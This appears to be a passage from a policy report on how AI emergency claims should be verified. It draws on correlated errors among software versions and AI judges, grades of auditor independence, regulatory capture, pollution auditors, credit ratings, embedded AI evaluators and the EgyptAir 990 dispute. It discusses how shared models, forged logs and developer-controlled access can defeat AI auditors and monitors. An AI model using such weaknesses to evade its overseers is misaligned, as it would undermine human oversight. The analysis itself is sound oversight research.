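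Verifiers that never speak to each other may still share evidence or methods, so independence is harder to get than it looks. Dietrich (2008) argues that no interpretation of the probabilities justifies both the independence and the competence that Condorcet's jury theorem assumes. If we take the shared evidence as given, the verifiers may judge it independently, but when that evidence is misleading, each may be more likely to be wrong than right. Suppose that a forged log has a 70% chance of fooling each of three verifiers. If they judge it independently, a majority is fooled 78.4% of the time, and a larger panel would be fooled even more often.

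### Verifiers that sometimes err together

In a simple model of correlated error, all three verifiers share one outcome with probability r and otherwise err independently. The correlation between any two verifiers' errors is then r, which ranges from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical).

If r = 0.3, which is again only an illustration, the verifiers share an outcome 30% of the time. For an untrue claim, that shared outcome is wrong in a tenth of cases, which adds 3 percentage points of false confirmation under every rule. The earlier figures apply to the other 70% of cases, so the false-confirmation rate is 3% + 0.7 × 2.8%, or about 5.0%, for a majority and 3% + 0.7 × 0.1%, or about 3.1%, for unanimity. The same method applies to missed emergencies, where shared outcomes add 0.3 × 20% = 6 percentage points under every rule.

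| Rule for confirming a claim | False confirmation, independent | False confirmation, r = 0.3 | Missed emergency, independent | Missed emergency, r = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One verifier | 10% | 10% | 20% | 20% |
| Any one of three | 27.1% | 22.0% | 0.8% | 6.6% |
| Majority of three | 2.8% | 5.0% | 10.4% | 13.3% |
| All three | 0.1% | 3.1% | 48.8% | 40.2% |

Requiring unanimity loses the most, because its main advantage is that it almost never confirms an untrue claim, and with r = 0.3 it does so about 30 times as often as before. Adding a fourth or a tenth verifier with the same weakness does not lower the 3% rate.

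If one claim in ten is true, a claim that all three verifiers confirm is about 98% likely to be true when their errors are independent, but 68% likely when their errors are correlated at r = 0.3. In the correlated case, a government that treated unanimous confirmation as near-proof would be wrong almost a third of the time.

### Programs written separately

Software engineers have carefully tested whether separately written programs fail independently, because some of them hoped to use that independence to build reliable systems. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and a computer runs all the versions and uses the majority output. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, had 27 students at two American universities each write a program that decides from radar data whether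 to launch an interceptor missile. The students worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it. After each program had passed 200 acceptance tests, the researchers ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a program they trusted.

Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, whereas independent failures at the same rates would have produced only about 126 such inputs. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once. Programs from different universities also shared faults. Four programmers, for instance, assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was equivalent to comparing the angles, which is true in exact arithmetic but not at a computer's limited precision. Knight and Leveson thought that some parts of a problem may be harder than others,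 so people make mistakes in the same places. This would also apply to investigators checking AI emergency claims.

Algirdas Avizienis, who helped invent the method, and several of his former students objected that the experiment was small, the programming casual and the testing inadequate. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that their programs had failed less often than those in the critics' own studies, where failure rates were available, and that the critics' latest study had not tested independence. They also cited a NASA-led project, *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, which used 20 programs from four universities and again found dependent failures. One of the critics, John Kelly, was part of that project's group. The objection about scale is partly fair, since all these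 programs were short, but there is no evidence that longer ones would fail more independently.

Extra versions greatly reduced failures in the experiment. According to the reply, a single program failed on about 700 inputs per million on average, while three programs voting together failed on 40 per million. If the programs had failed independently, the rate for three would have been roughly 1 per million.

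*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers. The agent, the underlying model and the programming language varied, and 48 of 69 attempts passed the acceptance tests. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with the 115 expected if they had failed independently. Having the programs vote in groups of three cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. The worst single program failed 10,469 times and the worst group of three failed 419 times, so voting protected well against one bad program but poorly against a mistake that several shared.

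Many of the shared failures came from hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. An emergency claim can be ambiguous too. If three verifiers are asked "did an AI system cause this?" and nobody has said whether a person using an AI tool counts, they may all misread the question in the same way.

### What AI verifiers share

Verifiers of an AI incident often all depend on one developer's logs, so a forgery like the ones in OpenAI's transcripts could mislead them all. Laboratories that try to reproduce an incident with the same test environment also share its faults, and one contractor had already built tests for several developers. Pressure on all the verifiers at once would also raise r.

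The AI models that verifiers use for analysis are the source of correlation with the best measurements. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families the task of judging how one sentence relates to another, for example whether it follows from it or contradicts it. The answer most people gave, out of 100 for each item, counted as correct. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. To turn this into a number of votes, Kohli used a formula from survey statistics, in which n judges with average error correlation ρ are worth

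n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

independent ones. For nine judges this gives 2.2. However many judges one adds, the figure never exceeds 1/ρ, here about 2.6. Three verifiers with the illustrative r of 0.3 would be worth about 1.9.

The majority vote of Kohli's panel was right 72% of the time, against roughly 94% if the same judges had erred independently. Even when all nine agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time. On two further sets of questions, the best single model clearly beat the panel. Judging sentences is very different from reading attack logs, and people disagree about many of these sentences, so the figure of 0.39 may not carry over to incident work, but extra verifiers would probably still help less than they would if their errors were independent.

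Using a model from a different company may not help much. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer share more errors, as do more accurate models. But in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), leading models from different providers had an average error correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 among Google's Gemini models. These leading models shared fewer errors with openly downloadable models, so a verifier might gain more from adding one of those than a second market leader. Using a different type of system does not guarantee different errors either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a cheaper kind of automatic judge, though the study could not determine which of several causes was responsible.

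### Grading independence

Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, propose three separate grades for audits of AI agents, whereas codes of professional ethics usually treat an auditor as either independent or not. The grades would also suit the verification of emergency claims. They use "substrate" to mean the technical components an AI system depends on, such as its model, tools and safety filters.

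| Grade | Who controls the auditor | Substrate shared with the audited system | Who could alter the evidence undetected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The system or its operators | Same model, tools and hosting | The system itself, since it wrote the account |
| 1 | Another team in the same organisation | Another version of the model, with some shared tools or hosting | The company that keeps the logs |
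| 2 | A separate organisation that the audited party pays | Another vendor's model and tools | Only someone who fabricated records before signing them |
| 3 | A third party, such as a regulator, that appoints and pays the auditor and can enforce access | No shared AI component, and a separate route to the data | Only someone who broke the secure hardware that produced the records |

The overall grade is the lowest of the three. A regulator's auditor therefore scores 0 if it runs the audited company's own model on the company's self-reported logs, regardless of its legal powers. A single official verifier could easily depend on the company in this way.

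METR and Redwood's investigation of OpenAI would also get low grades. The team belonged to separate organisations and took no payment, which is worth about a 2 in the first column. But it used an OpenAI model for most of the analysis and relied on OpenAI's logs, so its other grades could hardly exceed 1. This seems harsh on an investigation that contradicted OpenAI. The protocol also makes allowance for people who redo a check themselves, because they share no software with the system. The low grade is a fair warning about how the investigation could have failed, but it is weak evidence that it did.

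Evidence can also be genuine but incomplete. Ghanem and Al-Bander want each important record to state what it covers and what its keeper left out, because a signature doesn't prove that a log is complete. OpenAI's first batch of transcripts, which held about 30% of the relevant activity, would have needed such a statement.

In their mathematical model, if a shared component makes every auditor miss the same fault with some fixed probability, adding more auditors with that component cannot reduce the risk below that probability, but adding one without it can. Applying Kohli's result to the model and assuming that each auditor misses 10% of faults, they estimate this minimum at up to 4.6%. Two auditors with nothing in common would both miss a fault only 1% of the time.

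Taiko Toeda, who replicated their calculations, pointed out that 4.6% is an upper limit. The same correlation can arise when some cases are merely harder than others, and then a large enough panel judges most of them correctly. The results of the simple three-verifier model also depend on the source of the correlation. If the correlation of 0.3 came from a smooth spread of difficulty (a beta distribution, as in Toeda's example), the false confirmation rate would fall from 3.1% to 1.9% under unanimity but rise from 5.0% to 7.3% under majority rule, because exactly two verifiers would err more often. Knowing how often pairs of verifiers agree is therefore not enough to choose a decision rule.

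In the model's comparison of audits, an outside firm that used the audited company's model family caught, in the worst case, 8.9% of the faults the system had missed, whereas an internal team with different technology and tamper-proof records caught 51.6%. Ghanem and Al-Bander chose the inputs themselves and warn against quoting such figures as detection rates for real systems. The model also counts missed faults but not false alarms. By that measure, "any one" would always be the best decision rule, even though it would help a government looking for a pretext.

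They propose planting known faults in test systems and measuring which auditors miss the same ones. Governments could do the same with staged incidents, including fake emergencies, and roughly estimate r before a real claim arrives. Staged cases would be less informative about rare failures. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argued that experiments cannot establish that programs fail independently at the extreme reliability life-critical systems need, because the failures are too rare. Verifiers of AI emergencies will have far fewer test cases than a program tested on a million inputs.

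## Is one body easier to capture than several?

A captured verifier errs in the direction somebody else wants, rather than by accident as an honest one does. If there are several verifiers, someone who wants to capture one can target the weakest. The methods can be subtler than bribery. A government can cut a verifier's budget or replace its head, a developer can withdraw its access, and its staff may hope to work later for the company they are checking.

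A government that has claimed an emergency may press for confirmation, while a developer or foreign state it accuses may press for rejection. An arrangement that resists pressure from one side may be weak against pressure from the other.

### The case for several

A claimant has to win over only one set of officials if there is one verifier, but may have to win over several if there are four, since any verifier it fails to persuade can publish evidence that contradicts the others. For example, if OpenAI had wanted to deny its part in the July attack, it would have needed Hugging Face to keep quiet about the traces of OpenAI's systems in Hugging Face's records.

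Economists model capture as a secret deal, or side contract, in which a regulator hides what it knows and the firm it oversees rewards it. To prevent such deals, the government has to make honesty worth more to the regulator than anything the firm would offer, which is expensive. In *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior*, Laffont and Martimort (1999) show that splitting the regulator's tasks and means of monitoring among several regulators can make these deals easier to prevent, roughly because a regulator that holds only part of the evidence can do less for the firm by hiding it.

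The result assumes that the regulators are not benevolent, so each would take a deal that paid well enough. It also assumes that they compete, whereas regulators that colluded could act as one. Finally, it assumes that the regulators make the offers and that each offer is "safe", meaning that the firm would accept it whatever its private characteristics, such as its true costs. Laffont and Martimort find that the result still holds when the firm's preferences or the order of events change, but only if the offers are safe.

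Their model only partly fits AI emergency claims, because in it each regulator does a different part of the work, while in parallel verification several bodies do the same work. It would better fit a system in which one body examines the developer's logs and another the victim's servers. The model is also about which arrangement is best for society, and a government that is making the claim itself may not want that arrangement.

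*Renegotiation design with multiple regulators* (Martimort, 1999) models two regulators, one of which moves first. Compared with a single regulator, they leave the firm with less of the profit it earns by knowing more than they do, but the outcome is less efficient.

Outsiders can provide some of the same protection without being regulators. *The Politics of Government Decision Making* (Laffont and Tirole, 1988) describes a regulator that may side with the industry and a public hearing that gives watchdog groups a chance to change its proposal. How much the hearing helps depends on how effective the watchdogs are. A single official verifier that had to publish a draft and answer objections would face a similar check.

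### The case for one

A legislature can protect one body from capture more easily than several. It can guarantee the body's budget for several years, appoint its leaders for fixed terms and allow their dismissal only for misconduct. It can also require the body to publish its evidence and its contacts with the claimant. Journalists and legislators can watch one body more closely than six, and it is clear who is responsible if a finding turns out to be wrong.

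Splitting one body's budget among six might leave each worried about its next grant. A claimant could then win them over one at a time, or they might compete to please it. Regulators also compete in Laffont and Martimort's model, but there the competition makes deals with the firm harder to sustain. If verifiers compete for the claimant's money or goodwill, such deals could become easier to sustain.

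Legal protections work only if governments respect them. American law lets a president remove members of the Federal Trade Commission for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, but in March 2025 Trump dismissed two of them without alleging any of these grounds. The Commerce Department's testing centre, which still has no permanent head, has even less protection. Most of the case for a single body therefore applies to one that the United States would still have to create.

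### How the decision rule changes the target

Suppose that capturing a single well-protected body takes 10 units of influence, in any mixture of money, favours and threats. Capturing three smaller verifiers takes 2, 4 and 6 units respectively. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how much the difficulty of capture depends on the decision rule.

| Arrangement | Cheapest way to get an untrue claim confirmed | Cheapest way to block a true claim |
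|---|---|---|
| Single official verifier | 10 | 10 |
| Any one of three | 2 | 12 |
| Majority of three | 6 | 6 |
| All three | 12 | 2 |

If one endorsement is enough, the claimant can go to the weakest verifier, and each additional verifier gives it another target. The claimant may even set up a new verifier, much as some governments invite friendly groups to observe their elections. If all the verifiers must agree, an accused developer can block a true claim by capturing only the weakest. It might not have to capture any of them, since it could withhold the logs they need to confirm the claim.

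A majority rule protects equally against both sides, but here it does worse than the single body. It would do better only if capturing its two weakest members took more than 10 units in total. Several verifiers are therefore a safeguard if each is reasonably hard to capture, but adding a weak one can make capture easier.

The prices don't include the risk of exposure. If each verifier had a 20% chance of making an improper approach public, someone who had to approach all three would face a 49% chance of exposure. This favours several verifiers if the approach is something to be ashamed of. A government that openly withholds access on security grounds has much less to fear from publicity.

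### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best experimental evidence on captured verifiers comes from Gujarat, India. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) studied 473 industrial plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. Since 1996, such plants had been required to submit a yearly pollution audit to the state regulator, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

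The system's rules included safeguards. A team could audit at most 15 plants a year, an audit firm could serve the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors that filed false reports. But plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while a proper one cost roughly 40,000 at a typical textile plant, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

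The researchers randomly chose about half the plants for a different system, which had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to those of the colleges.

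Toward the end of the experiment, the colleges also made surprise visits to plants under the old system. They found that 29% of audits there had falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit, and many of the reported figures were just below it. Auditors under the new system were 23 percentage points less likely to make such a false report, a fall of about 80%. Plants under the new system also cut their pollution, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. The dirtiest plants cut it most, which makes sense because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for them.

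Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and Duflo and colleagues found that the same firms reported more honestly when someone other than the company being audited chose and paid them. This suggests that a verifier's terms of work matter more than its character.

The experiment did not test whether several verifiers are better than one. Gujarat already had dozens of audit firms, and because plants could choose among them, a firm with a reputation for leniency could win business. The new system still gave each plant one auditor, but colleges that could never be hired to audit those plants also checked a sample of the readings. Duflo and colleagues could not separate the effects of the new system's four parts, so nobody knows how much this second check contributed.

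Duflo and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to other sectors. The lesson about appointment and payment probably applies to AI, since a developer that picks its evaluator has the same motive as the owner of a polluting plant. The repeat measurements are harder to copy, because a college can return to a chimney ten days later but an AI emergency happens only once. But a second team could re-examine preserved logs, and staged incidents could expose both dishonest verifiers and shared errors. Duflo and colleagues cite a theoretical argument for a similar test, in which an employer secretly changes the conditions to see whether the inspector reports the change.

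### Competition among credit-rating agencies

Credit-rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to default, and the borrower usually pays for the rating. Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) long dominated the business, and many politicians and investors thought more competition would improve it. Becker and Milbourn (2011) tested this in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* by following the growth of a third agency, Fitch. In the median industry, Fitch issued fewer than one in ten corporate bond ratings in 1997 and about a third in 2007. Its share grew much faster in some industries than in others, so Becker and Milbourn could compare how Moody's and S&P behaved under more and less competition.

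Where Fitch's share was higher, Moody's and S&P gave more favorable ratings, and their ratings were less informative about bond yields. S&P's ratings also predicted default less accurately. In one calculation, firms that S&P rated speculative were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as firms it rated investment grade when Fitch's share was at the 25th percentile, but only 2.2 times as likely when Fitch's share was at the 75th.

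Fitch might have grown fastest in industries where default was already hard to predict. If so, competition would not be to blame. Becker and Milbourn found that accounting figures predicted default no worse in those industries, and that Fitch's growth was unrelated to several measures of profitability and borrowing. They also predicted Fitch's later share from its 1995 share alone, so that later events could not affect the prediction. Economists still treat the question as open. *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2015) returned to Fitch's market share to address the possibility that some other factor was involved.

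One explanation is that competition reduced the future profits an agency could expect from a good reputation, which weakened its incentive to protect that reputation. Defaults are rare and may come years after the rating, so investors are slow to learn which agencies were careless. Another explanation is that borrowers shopped for ratings, but Moody's and S&P already rated almost every corporate bond that Fitch did, which makes the simplest version of this explanation less likely.

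Fitch's arrival also changed a decision rule. Until July 2005, an important Lehman Brothers bond index classified each bond by the lower of its Moody's and S&P ratings, so both agencies had to rate a bond investment grade for it to count as such. Lehman then added Fitch and used the middle of the three ratings, so a bond needed an investment-grade rating from only two of the three agencies. When Moody's and S&P disagreed about whether a bond was investment grade, Fitch's rating now decided how the index classified it.

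More competition does not always lead to leniency. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality* examined ratings of governments from 2000 to 2016. Moody's and S&P gave higher ratings after Fitch gained market share, but lower ratings after DBRS, a smaller agency, gained share. It also found that pressure from regulators weakened any tendency to inflate ratings to win business.

The credit-rating evidence applies most directly to a market in which developers pay competing evaluators. As with defaults, the truth about an emergency claim may emerge too late to punish a careless verifier. The evidence is much less relevant to universities or other states' institutes, which do not sell their findings to the party they check. They may still compete for other things that party controls, such as access.

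### Britain's institute loses its access and regains it

Britain's AI Security Institute looks hard for an American claimant to capture. The British government appoints its staff and funds it, and Reporter.gr's *«Μπλόκο» σε OpenAI και Anthropic πριν δώσουν νέα μοντέλα AI στη Βρετανία* puts its budget at about 66 million pounds a year. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* describes it as the best-funded government-backed AI body in the world. But it depends on American companies to let it test their models.

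In September 2026, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give the institute their newest models until US authorities had tested them. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*, citing Politico, attributes the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior US official said Washington wanted to make sure American systems were secure first. Although this was not an order, Enikos.gr's *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν* describes the companies as having to choose between keeping their models from the institute and displeasing the White House.

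Anthropic had already withheld Claude Mythos 5.1, which it launched on 1 September. Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, told a parliamentary committee that no organisation outside the United States had access to the model, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. He added that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, so it had not lost all access to new models.

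The US soon reversed its decision. The Telegraph reported on 11 October that developers could again share models with the institute before release, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, confirmed this the next day. NDTV Profit reported that, when asked whether the agreement would last, he told Bloomberg that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

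Nothing suggests that the institute softened a finding to get its access back, and wanting to fix American systems first is a legitimate reason for delay. The dispute also concerned tests before release, not the investigation of an incident. But the institute would depend on the same kind of access in an emergency. If Washington said that a foreign group had used an American model to cause a blackout, and asked its allies to join in sanctions, the institute would need that model and the developer's logs to check the claim. Washington could ask the developer to withhold both. Even a delay of a few weeks might make the check too late, because the sanctions could already be in force.

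The institute would be in a stronger position if anyone could download the model, though it would still need the logs to establish who had used it. For closed American models, its finding is less independent of Washington than its separate funding suggests. Even without threats, it also has a reason to word any criticism of Washington carefully.

### Evaluators who depend on developers

Developers have begun to bring verifiers inside their companies. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to admit "embedded evaluators", outsiders with access comparable to an employee's. They can observe a model during training, speak to staff and report incidents. Six days later, Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) named the consulting firm Accenture as a partner. Each company expects to invest at least a billion dollars over five years.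 Anthropic acknowledged that there are not yet any standards for what such evaluators may see or how they should report, nor a settled way to fund them.

Anthropic pays Accenture directly for now, although it says the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter setting minimum conditions for independence. They wrote that evaluators should not belong to or answer to a frontier AI company, have other significant business with one, or accept any reward that depends on their findings.

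Accenture appears to fail the condition about other business. It has run a joint business group with Anthropic under a partnership announced in December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Critics of such ties often cite Arthur Andersen, the auditor of the energy company Enron. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, recall that Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from Enron and ignored signs of fraud. They also list less obvious sources of bias, such as owning shares in the developer or later taking a job there.

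A flat fee would satisfy the letter's rule on rewards, but a client that dislikes a report can still decline to renew the contract. Embedded evaluators will see far more than outsiders, but they will also work alongside the people they are judging, and that close daily contact may be a problem even without money. Duflo and colleagues cite work by Max Bazerman and others suggesting that auditors find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial when they are deeply involved in a client's interests.

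Several non-profit evaluators refuse developers' money. METR takes none from AI companies or their executives, though David Sacks, a former White House adviser, has questioned its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that AVERI, an auditing non-profit, has a similar policy. But developers control access, so METR felt pressure to stay on good terms with OpenAI. METR evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 without pay, and Anthropic could review and edit the summary, though METR approved the final text. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes the balance of power between evaluators and companies as lopsided.

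On 16 November, OpenAI made agreements with the evaluators Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes Apollo's terms, which are a useful example of what an evaluator can negotiate. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but it may not ask for removals because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the removals affect its conclusions. It cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can tell readers so.

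These terms make findings harder to suppress, but they give OpenAI some control over testimony, and investigators often learn from testimony where to look. thezvi welcomed the agreements but argued that they fall short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised in September.

Employees may also hesitate to talk. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three people in October, two of whom believed it was because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI denied this and said they had broken its rules on sensitive information. One of them said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Hiring four evaluators instead of one would not help much if all four relied on the same frightened employees for information.

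### One licensed verifier or a market of them

Lawmakers could take the choice of verifier away from developers by licensing verifiers. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft federal bill under which the Commerce Department's testing centre would license "independent verification organisations" to oversee the most powerful models. An organisation that found an imminent threat would notify the US Attorney General and participating states' attorneys general, who could ask a court to intervene. Connecticut has authorised a voluntary pilot, and Virginia has ordered a study, according to Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*.

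Supporters of a market expect it to bring in money and talent. A commentary in Fortune (2026) argues that another bill, the FRONTIER Act, would turn independent verification into a field of its own, attracting engineers, auditors and eventually insurers. This would help with checking emergency claims, because verifiers can make little use of expertise that exists only inside the accused company.

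Developers would be the customers, so if they can choose among licensed verifiers, verifiers could win business by being lenient, as happened in Gujarat. Fathom, which promotes the licensing model, sees the choice between a single organisation and a market as an open question. It wants more such organisations, but concedes that competition suits voluntary checks on ordinary harms more naturally than compulsory checks on catastrophic risks, the category that includes emergency claims.

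The proposals differ on who would choose the auditor. According to Fathom, OpenAI would have each developer hire its own, whereas Anthropic has called for licensing, pooled funding and safeguards against shopping for lenient evaluators. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) recommend standard terms of engagement, disclosure of financial ties and a waiting period for people who move between developers and auditors. They also call for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. Many of these writers work for organisations that do such audits, so they have an interest in the field's growth, but several of their recommendations would restrict their own employers.

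They also propose an "auditor of auditors" with the power to withdraw accreditation, modelled on the non-profit board that has overseen American financial auditors since 2002. This body could also assign verifiers at random and pay them from a common fund, as the researchers did in Gujarat, so that neither a claimant nor an accused developer could choose its own verifier. But a government that controlled the body could accredit only friendly verifiers, or withdraw accreditation from one that had contradicted it. The body would therefore need the same secure budget and fixed terms as a single official verifier.

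## What happened when national air-crash investigators disagreed?

Air-crash investigation falls between having one official verifier and having several. Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty on international civil aviation, puts one state in charge of each investigation and lets other states with a stake in the result take part. After a few well-known crashes, participating states rejected the lead investigator's conclusion even though they had seen much of the same evidence.

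### One lead, several participants

The state where an aircraft crashes leads the investigation. If the aircraft comes down in international waters, the state that registered it leads. Either can delegate the investigation to another state. The states that registered, operated, designed or built the aircraft may each appoint an accredited representative, who can bring technical advisers, often from the airline or the manufacturer. These representatives may examine the wreckage, see all relevant evidence, help read out the flight recorders and suggest questions for witnesses. A state whose only link to the crash is that its citizens died has fewer rights, mainly to visit the site and receive information that the lead state has approved for release.

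Before publishing, the lead sends these states a draft and gives them 60 days to comment. It must then either amend the draft to include the substance of a comment or, if the commenting state wishes, append the comment to the final report. The commenting states do not vote and cannot block the report. Annex 13 also limits the investigation's purpose to preventing future accidents. Courts and prosecutors investigate blame separately.

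### EgyptAir 990: the same recordings, two explanations

On 31 October 1999, a Boeing 767 flying from New York to Cairo dived into the Atlantic south of Nantucket, killing all 217 people on board. The plane fell in international waters, so Egypt had the right to lead the investigation, but within a day Egypt handed it to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). An Egyptian team joined the NTSB's working groups and stayed with the investigation for 18 months. The two sides still produced separate reports, the NTSB's *EgyptAir Flight 990* (2002) and the Egyptian Civil Aviation Authority's *Report of Investigation of Accident*.

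They agree on most of what the recorders captured. The flight carried two crews, and about 20 minutes after take-off the relief first officer asked to take the co-pilot's seat, hours earlier than usual. At 1:48 the captain went to the toilet. The relief first officer said quietly, in Arabic, "I rely on God". About a minute later the autopilot went off, the throttles moved back to idle, and the elevators, the hinged surfaces on the tail that raise or lower the nose, pitched the aircraft into a dive. Twelve seconds into the dive the captain returned and asked what was happening. The aircraft began to pull out, then the left elevator moved up while the right one moved down, and somebody cut off fuel to both engines. The captain said "pull with me" several times before the recorders lost power.

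The two sides drew different conclusions from almost every one of these events.

| Evidence | NTSB | Egyptian Civil Aviation Authority |
|---|---|---|
| "I rely on God", said 11 times | He repeated it calmly and never called for help, which does not fit a pilot facing an unexpected fault | Egyptians say it before everyday tasks, and never before doing something bad |
| Three unclear syllables, heard by four of the listeners as "control it" | Nobody can make them out, and the relief first officer was alone | Somebody else was in the cockpit |
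| One elevator up, the other down | The captain was pulling while the relief first officer pushed | Airflow near the speed of sound moved them, or the right elevator had broken off |
| Fuel cut to the engines | The relief first officer was working against the recovery | The crew may have thought the engines had failed, and this is the first step in restarting them |
| "Pull with me" | The relief first officer was not pulling | The two men were cooperating |

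Some of these disagreements are about the relief first officer's words and tone of voice. The NTSB first translated his phrase as "I place my fate in the hands of God" and later corrected it. The first translation sounds much more like a farewell than the corrected one. An Egyptian psychiatrist who listened to the recording heard apprehension in his voice. The NTSB measured the pitch of both men's voices and found no significant rise in the relief first officer's, whereas the captain's was about 65% higher during his last pleas than in routine flight. The measurement is better evidence than one listener's impression, though a steady voice doesn't prove that the relief first officer meant to crash the plane.

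### How each side tested the elevators

A mechanical fault was easier to test. Three hydraulic actuators move each of the 767's elevators. If two jam in the nose-down position, they can overpower the third, and the pilots lose control of that elevator.

The NTSB narrowed the possible faults to four, each of which required two things to fail. One was a jam of two actuators. Tests and calculations showed that this would have driven the right elevator to about 6 degrees nose-down and made it unresponsive to any attempt to raise the nose. The flight recorder showed that the right elevator first moved to only 3.8 degrees and the left to 3.4, and that both then moved in ways a jammed elevator could not. For a jam to explain the first movement, the aerodynamic data would have had to be wrong by about 79%. Pilots from Boeing, EgyptAir, the NTSB and the US aviation regulator tried the faults in a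 simulator and consistently recovered.

The Egyptian Civil Aviation Authority made its own calculation. Each jammed actuator pushes with a pressure of 2,890 pounds per square inch, and the healthy one resists with 3,600, so the net force, measured in units of one actuator, is

(2,890 + 2,890 − 3,600) / 2,890 ≈ 0.75

The Egyptian team used Boeing's data to calculate where a force of that size would hold the right elevator as the aircraft gained speed. The right elevator reached the calculated position about 14 seconds after the elevators began to move down. It then stayed within 0.3 degrees of that position until the aircraft reached 91% of the speed of sound, the limit of Boeing's validated data.

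Each side had a test that favoured its own explanation, partly because they compared different parts of the dive. The NTSB gave weight to the first movement. The Egyptian team excluded it, arguing that its speed depended on exactly where the valves had jammed, which nobody could know. This is a fair technical point, but the exclusion also removed the part of the record that fitted a jam worst.

The Egyptian team's best criticism was of the simulator. It had a fixed base, so it could not reproduce the forces that at one point lifted the crew from their seats. Boeing had also programmed it with engineering predictions that did not exactly match the results of ground tests on a real 767. The team described this problem of correlated error: "Having two sources that repeat the same errors does not correct the errors." The NTSB acknowledged the simulator's limits but judged that they did not affect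 the result. The Egyptian calculation also relied on Boeing's data, and the Egyptian report itself notes that a pilot in the captain's seat could recover the aircraft in the simulator with the right elevator stuck at 6 degrees.

One of the actuators recovered from the right elevator had a sheared pin and a displaced spring. The Egyptian team thought this damage had happened before the crash. The NTSB measured the gaps inside the actuator's valve and found them too wide for the spring to cause a jam, but it conceded that it could not tell from the wreckage alone whether the valve had jammed.

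The throttle movement is the hardest evidence to reconcile with the mechanical explanation. The throttles moved to idle about a second before the elevators pitched the aircraft down. They moved more than twice as fast as the automatic system could have moved them, and further back than it could have put them. Somebody therefore pulled them back while the aircraft was still flying level. The Egyptian report explains this as an attempt to control speed early in the dive, but the dive had not yet begun. The American explanation accounts for more of the evidence, although the NTSB said it had not determined why the relief first officer acted as he did.

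The Egyptian team wrote that the evidence could not identify any one cause. It called a mechanical defect "plausible and likely" and left open the possibility that the relief first officer had dived to avoid another object.

### What Egypt gained from taking part

The Egyptian team changed the investigation more than the final disagreement suggests. According to the team's formal response, which the NTSB attached to its own report, the NTSB examined the metal of the elevator parts only after an Egyptian member insisted in January 2000. The team also says it found errors in five successive "final" versions of the flight-recorder data, and that its demands led to more simulator tests.

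In June 2000, the head of the Egyptian authority took his concerns about the 767's elevators directly to the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Tests then showed that a routine maintenance check could miss broken rivets in the linkage that controls the elevator actuators. The FAA issued an emergency order in August 2000 and a stricter one in March 2001, so airlines around the world had to inspect their 767s more carefully. These inspections made flying safer, regardless of what caused the EgyptAir 990 crash. A lead investigator who was convinced that a pilot was responsible would have had less reason to look for problems with the elevators.

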